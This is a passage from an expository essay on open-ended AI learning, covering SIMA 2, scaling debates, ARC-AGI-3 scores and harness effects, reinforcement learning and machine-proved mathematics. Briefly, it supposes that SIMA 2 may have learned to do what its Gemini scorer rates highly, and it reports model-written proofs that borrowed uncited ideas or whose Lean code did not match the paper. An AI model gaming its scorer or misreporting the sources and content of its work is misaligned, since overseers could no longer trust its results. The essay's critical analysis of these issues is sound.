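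People chose the tasks in SIMA 2's main training, but the SIMA Team also tried having Gemini choose them. One Gemini model proposed tasks in the game ASKA, and another watched SIMA 2's attempts and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. In a simpler version with a fixed list of tasks, it succeeded on less than a quarter of them at first and eventually on all of them. Its final average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

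Gemini awarded the scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini rates highly. Its progress through the game is more convincing evidence. After training on tasks Gemini proposed, and with a person giving it instructions, SIMA 2 built a shelter within an hour, which the original version could not do. The game's rules determine whether a player can build a shelter, so a generous score from Gemini would not have helped.

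Unlike universal search, this set-up uses a model, Gemini, to choose its own problems. Gemini is guided by what it learned from human writing and by a prompt for skills that help a player progress. The SIMA Team suggests that such an agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly, but these experiments were too limited to show that.

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) returns to XLand's approach with a much less restricted generator. XLand's generator can only combine a short list of objects and relations, but this one is a language model that can write and run code, so it can create new objects and rules. People describe a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles, and the model creates games, tasks and verifiers for practising it. Agents trained on these games also showed some ability in games built with different software, without further training. In practice, the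 generator is still limited by the skills people ask for and the kinds of game the model tends to write. A critic could test whether these limits matter by finding a kind of game the generator never produces and checking whether the agents fail at it, as AdA failed when it needed a tool.

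## Language models: one training objective, many tasks

Training a language model doesn't require a task generator, because people have already written examples of almost every task that involves writing. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it assigns probability p to the actual next token, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so a higher probability means a lower loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens.

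This goal is as narrow as checkmate, but the vocabulary can express anything that people write, and some tokens are hard to predict without a particular skill. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408" and the answer is a single token. A model that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next has 900 options and a loss of about 9.8 bits. A model that can multiply has a loss near zero, so training favours multiplication even though the objective doesn't mention it. But if such answers make up one token in a million, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits. A small network will reduce its loss more by using its parameters for grammar and common facts, which is one reason rarer skills may need a larger network.

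Arithmetic did appear this way in GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). In the researchers' tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a 13-billion-parameter version got about half right. GPT-3 also got 80 per cent of three-digit sums right. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

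### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 did these sums after seeing worked examples in its input. This is called in-context learning: a model picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay the same. For example, given the lines "dax 2 = dax dax" and "wug 3 = wug wug wug", followed by "fep 4 =", a capable model will write "fep" four times. The words are made up, so the model has to get the rule from the two examples. Training on ordinary text develops this ability, because a glossary or a table also sets up a convention that helps to predict what follows. AdA learned new games in a similar way, with frozen parameters and a changing memory.

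The examples can remind a model of a task it already knows or teach it a modified one, and larger models are better at learning the modified one. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and models still classified new sentences almost as well, which suggests they already knew the task. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant a bad review. Small models mostly ignored the change, while the largest ones followed the new labels despite what they had learned about the word.

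### The case for compute and its critics

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but those systems later lost to general methods that could use more compute. He singled out two such methods, search and learning.

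The scaling hypothesis applies this to neural networks. It says that general abilities will keep emerging as developers train much the same kind of network with more parameters, data and compute. Its main support is a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When they divided compute well between network size and training, the loss L fell with compute C roughly as

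L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. The law cannot hold forever, since some of what people write is unpredictable. It also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. A smooth improvement in prediction can look like a sudden new skill. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent.

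The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker argued in 2022 that "general intelligence" is not a meaningful goal for scaling. In his view, intelligence means using information to reach a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and somebody has to build the goal in. GPT-3's goal was to extend text, whereas people use language to express intentions. He also pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, while a child speaks well after three years. That comparison is a good reason to doubt that the model works like a human mind. His argument about goals is weaker, because a prompt can give a language model a new goal without anyone rebuilding it. Pinker thought the lack of intentions explained why nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, but people now use language models for both.

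François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce such skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His position has since changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper he worked on, maintains that models which answer without reasoning are limited to memorised patterns and interpolation between them. But it credits reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. It argues that they work best where the underlying model contains knowledge of the subject and a verifier can check the answers.

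Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects next-token prediction as a route to human-level intelligence. He argues that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n, which is 37 per cent for e = 0.001 and n = 1,000. This assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but the million-step Tower of Hanoi solution showed that voting can remove errors. He also argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract model of the world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops them.

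Sutton, too, criticised language models in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. So he doesn't think his essay *The Bitter Lesson* clearly favours language models, which depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge.

### ARC-AGI-3

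ARC-AGI-3 tests the disputed ability directly, because players have to discover each game's rules and goal. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games rely on things nearly everyone understands, such as objects that persist, simple geometry and other agents with their own aims. They use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

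Each game has several levels, which combine mechanics from earlier levels in harder ways. The designers tried to make every game new, and treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests of commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

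The score compares the player's actions with those of people. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for these games, gives the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25 per cent. The official test stops a model after five times the median human count, so a very inefficient solution earns about 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so completing the first three levels at the human baseline gives a score of 6/21, or 29 per cent.

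To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions. For each level, it ranked the people who finished from fewest actions to most and took the upper median, for example the third best of five. The designers reworked games that too few people solved. The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten completed each game, not that a typical person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

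The score counts only actions in the game. A model may calculate for any length of time between moves, so it can use run-time compute to test a plan in its reasoning instead of on the board.

### From 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April version of its paper. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different one. A harness is the software that passes each grid to the model and carries its actions back to the game.

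More recent models have scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores up to November, and *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news article (Faisal, 2026), gives the corresponding results for the standard harness.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
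| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. With the second harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It kept notes on the objects, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves, in a shorthand it had made up for the game.

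Roli and colleagues predicted that a robot could open its coconut only by luck or with a programmed answer, and these results count against that prediction. Levels that random play almost never solves come close to the robot's situation. The model gets a signal at the end of each level, and the easy first level helps it work out the goal, but nobody tells it what the objects do.

A defender of their argument can reply that these games are still small worlds. Each has a short list of possible actions, fixed rules and a definite way to win, which the designers defined but hid from the player. ARC Prize similarly says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that it was artificial general intelligence.

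### The effect of the harness

Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had already tested the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

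Astra's 37-point gap therefore can't come from training compute, since both scores belong to the same model. Higher spending during the test doesn't explain it either, since the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. According to the article, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 is misleading because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7.

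Which score is fairer depends on what we want to compare. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all of a provider's customers, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

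An early experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a good reason for that rule. Researchers built harnesses around three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. Much of the model's apparent adaptability came from the researchers' strategy, which happened to suit some games.

### Why compute cannot take all the credit

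More run-time compute raised Astra's score on the standard harness from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at maximum. The gains shrank with each step. The exception to the pattern was Astra's score with no reasoning effort, which was 35.2 per cent, higher than at low effort. Total cost was lowest at maximum effort, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

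The rise between March and September is much harder to attribute because the models came from different companies and differed in data, design and training methods as well as compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits long research and large efforts in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributed the July jump to stronger logical reasoning, but this describes the improvement rather than its cause.

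Training on similar games might also have contributed. The foundation believes that developers trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either intentionally or by accident. A developer can have a model generate millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites a Gemini 3 model that used the tests' colour code correctly although the prompt had not mentioned it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 make this strategy less effective but don't rule it out, because developers have been able to study sample games since July 2025.

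Small systems are further evidence that design matters. In the June round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, ARC Prize gave first place to Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that played by writing and running Python code. According to Faisal, the team won the final competition with 72.56 per cent, on a different hidden set of games from the one used to test the commercial models. Competition entries run under strict compute limits, but their developers may tailor them to this kind of game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99 to 100 per cent on the easier public games, including one from a run that cost $400. The agents with these scores write a program to model the game, check it against what they have observed and plan with it.

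To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would have to train several models on the same data by the same method, vary only the amount of training, and test them with the same harness. No published ARC-AGI-3 result comes from such a comparison.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

After learning to predict text, most recent models go through reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

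They usually measure this with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the base model, before reinforcement learning, solves each problem 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 per cent of the problems on average, and the base model solves 5 per cent. From 18 attempts onwards the base model is ahead, and with 100 it solves 99 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the trained model. Training has made the model much more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

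*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the success rate of a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's after 128 attempts per problem. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced, which suggests that they could already produce it. But training on a stronger model's answers did widen the range of reasoning a model could produce.

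A base model can also be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models stayed ahead. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and usually found at least one valid solution from the base model. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests.

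Other replies attribute the result to the training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed regardless of the number of attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, extra training reduced pass@k.

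Studies of skill composition make it easier to tell which abilities are new. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters, using meaningless names so that the model couldn't have met the functions before. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions helped the model with longer combinations it had never practised. Practising single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did learning from worked solutions to the two-function problems. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

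Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had been trained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when it had already mastered them. The skill carried over to a new kind of setting only if the original training included a little material from that setting, around 1 per cent. The effect of difficulty helps to explain the conflicting results, since a study that uses problems the base model can already solve will mostly find improved reliability.

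In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation took a position closer to that of Yue and colleagues. It argued in a paper that models still depend on task-specific training, but now learn ways of reasoning about a task instead of its answers. Astra's later success with unfamiliar games weakens this argument, but it doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not released Astra's base model, so outsiders can't compare the two over thousands of attempts.

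The difference between reliability and ability also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, pass@k for a large enough k will count the problem as solvable, just as universal search can in principle solve it. But a user with 100 attempts will almost certainly fail. Training that raises the success rate to 50 per cent gives that user something new, even if the base model could already produce every step.

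Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much compute such improvements require in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score on a test from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more training. Ord also estimated that a gain comparable to a full GPT generation would require about a million times more reinforcement learning. Early gains were feasible because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning. His estimate rests on a few charts from older models, and better methods could change how quickly scores rise with training. But the large compute requirement has a plausible explanation, since marking an answer right or wrong gives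 at most one bit of information about it, and the answer may be thousands of tokens long.

### Models trained on fixed data

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are not open-ended, because their training data are fixed. They reasoned that a model's output will stop surprising an observer who has learned the distribution of the data. They accepted that people may find a model open-ended for a while, because its subject matter is broad and human memory is limited.

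Their definition supports the claim for a model that starts afresh with each prompt. Suppose the model repeatedly receives the same kind of prompt, and each output is an independent sample from one distribution. An observer whose knowledge stops at time t will then have the same expected error for every later output, so the model fails the novelty condition, as would a larger model trained on more text.

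The conclusion doesn't apply to a model with memory, because its earlier outputs can affect its later ones. Hughes and colleagues recognise this, and say that a model's context could in principle let it recombine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside the model checks whether the results are valid. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Voyager proposes its own tasks, writes programs to carry them out and saves working programs in a library for later programs to use.

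Astra did something similar on a small scale when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program for finding its way around, then added others for combat and for handling moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Each program extended what it could do in that game. But the game had a finite number of levels, and no one has shown that such a library of programs keeps producing novel and learnable results for months. A limited memory will also fill up eventually.

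Further training also changes the parameters. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including records of the models' own interactions with people and the world, so the data aren't fixed. But models trained carelessly on their own output may lose variety and accuracy, a problem called model collapse. Checking the output before training on it reduces the risk, but only where a verifier exists.

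Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress would soon level off if developers only enlarged models and their fixed datasets. They argued that discovery depends on trying things and responding to the results, and that written records leave out most of this process. The models of 2026 aren't a proper test of that forecast, because developers added reinforcement learning, tools and better memory instead of relying on more text. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it either, since its games end when the player finds a solution the designers already knew. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a successor for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

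## Machine mathematics: fixed proof rules, unlimited theorems

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which their designers know how to win. But the rules for judging a solution are unusually strict. A mathematician can get an idea from anywhere, but a proof counts only if every step follows from what came before.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote it or how they found it. Users have built a shared library, Mathlib, of more than 200,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

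There are infinitely many theorems, and a short program with unlimited time would eventually prove every provable statement, much as universal search does. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if the rules are consistent, they leave some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. A user can settle one of these by adding an axiom, which changes what is provable. Adding a definition doesn't change that, but it can make proofs much shorter.

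Suppose we want the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 7. Define a ≡ b to mean that 7 divides a − b, and prove once that if a ≡ b and c ≡ d, then ac ≡ bd. The rest takes three steps:

1. 2^3 = 8 ≡ 1.
2. 2^99 = (2^3)^33 ≡ 1.
3. 2^100 = 2 × 2^99 ≡ 2, so the remainder is 2.

Without the definition, we could calculate the 31-digit number 2^100 and divide it by 7, or repeat an argument about multiples of 7 many times. Anyone can replace "≡" with its meaning throughout the short proof, and the kernel will accept the longer version. But the short proof is much easier to find. If there are ten plausible moves at each step, a blind search for a three-step proof has to try up to 1,000 candidates, compared with up to 10 billion for a ten-step proof. The difference in length can be far greater than this, as the logician Richard Statman showed in 1979 when he proved that removing the lemmas from a proof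 can lengthen it by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### AlphaProof: a proof as a game

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), treats proving a statement as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove. A move is a tactic, a command that carries out some reasoning, such as starting a proof by induction. Lean computes the new position after each move, and the player wins when the list is empty. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a search tries them, and the network learns from the results. The program loses a point for each move, so training favors short proofs.

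A chess program can get an opponent of its own strength by playing itself, but a prover needs a supply of suitable problems. To provide them for AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but even a wrong translation is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

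When AlphaProof faces a hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these and keeps retrying the original problem as it improves. Because it is training while it solves a single problem, the usual distinction between training and run-time compute does not hold here.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of more than 600 contestants solved. It did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants of each problem it solved.

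People supplied the rules of Lean, the library, the original million problems and an exact Lean statement of each Olympiad problem. AlphaProof also practised on variants that nobody wrote by hand, but only to prepare for problems that people had set.

### AlphaEvolve: programs with a score

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best example of something rather than a proof. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind system for these problems. People write a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores candidate programs. The system gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposes changes. The system then runs the new versions, stores the best and most varied ones, and repeats the process.

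The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The obvious method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. The new method also works on matrices whose entries are smaller matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly, and the saving grows with each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of the new method need about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

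AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

Momennejad and Raileanu object that systems like AlphaEvolve evolve pieces of code but don't build a small set of reusable operations with rules for combining them. The matrix method is useful in itself, but AlphaEvolve doesn't turn it into a concept it can use on the next problem.

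### From set problems to open ones

FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 (31 per cent) in early 2026, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch then found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

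These models could clearly solve a much wider range of problems than the 2025 models could. But as with ARC-AGI-3, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from compute.

A written proof is harder to grade than a numerical answer. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research questions they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. A second round tested publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best results had improved, but the models also produced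 a great deal of unusable output for people to sort through.

Another difficulty with open problems is establishing that they really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution.

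In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to disprove the conjecture himself, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Ten more results followed in August, each with a Lean proof. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) reads the figure as the cost per problem, and adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.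 Lean cannot detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because one family may cover several problems. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

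OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result required about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The prompts have not been published.

One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros would have real part exactly 1/2. The zeta result and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the zeta manuscript for readability.

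Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have computer-checked Lean proofs, and that OpenAI accepts that some of the others may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

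Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

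### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Finding it took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different proof. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Mathematicians who want to understand the verified solution may therefore have to reconstruct it from the code.

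The Lean statement can also differ from the problem people meant to pose. For example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial or false one. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems written in Lean, relies on human reviewers to catch such mistakes, and its maintainers plan to use AlphaProof to help.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture limits how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the running time of any algorithm for certain yes-or-no puzzles grows exponentially. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published a Lean version of this second result and that three specialists, including two who helped develop the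 hypothesis, are checking it. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of physicists but did not publish it, so mathematicians outside the committee cannot yet judge the claim.

### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Three weeks before the August results, Cao and Yang (2026) argued in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that systems like these search within a frame that people have supplied. They describe two gaps between such systems and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a new concept and keeping it for later use. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when no existing test can show its value.

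They define a useful new concept by its effect on a whole family of problems. Let s(f) be the length of the shortest solution to problem f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, s′(f) the same length once the concept is available, and c the length of the concept's own definition. The concept has to satisfy two conditions:

- It shortens the solutions by more than it costs: c + Σ s′(f) < Σ s(f).
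- It makes some problems solvable that were previously out of reach within the budget.

Suppose that "≡" and its basic lemma take 20 lines, and that each problem takes three lines with them and ten without. Three problems then take 29 lines instead of 30, so the definition meets the first condition by one line. It may also meet the second, because a blind search with ten possible moves per line and a limit of a million attempts finds the three-line proofs but not the ten-line ones. The two conditions are hard to combine, because an unsolved problem counts as infinitely long, which makes the totals meaningless if any problem stays unsolved. The first condition makes more sense if we apply it only to problems that can be solved with or without the definition.

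The budget in this definition matters because compute can replace a concept. With 10 billion attempts, the search would find the ten-line proofs without any new concept, though the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Cao and Yang say that larger models and longer searches do not necessarily bring a system closer to open-endedness, but they offer no experiment to support this and describe their framework as mainly conceptual.

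They also hold that combining existing concepts differs from inventing new ones. This distinction is hard to apply to Lean, where every definition, including those of groups and complex numbers, combines earlier ones. Momennejad and Raileanu's account, which emphasises combination, fits Lean better, but a system still has to identify which combinations deserve a name. Cao and Yang acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program that writes other programs, can do this in a limited way. It finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions, saves them as new functions and uses them in later tasks, though people supply the tasks and the test of success.

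Douglas Lenat's 1976 program, the Automated Mathematician, seemed to go further by rediscovering concepts such as prime numbers. It did this by modifying small programs according to rules about what was interesting. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics.

### Why a proof checker cannot close the verifier gap

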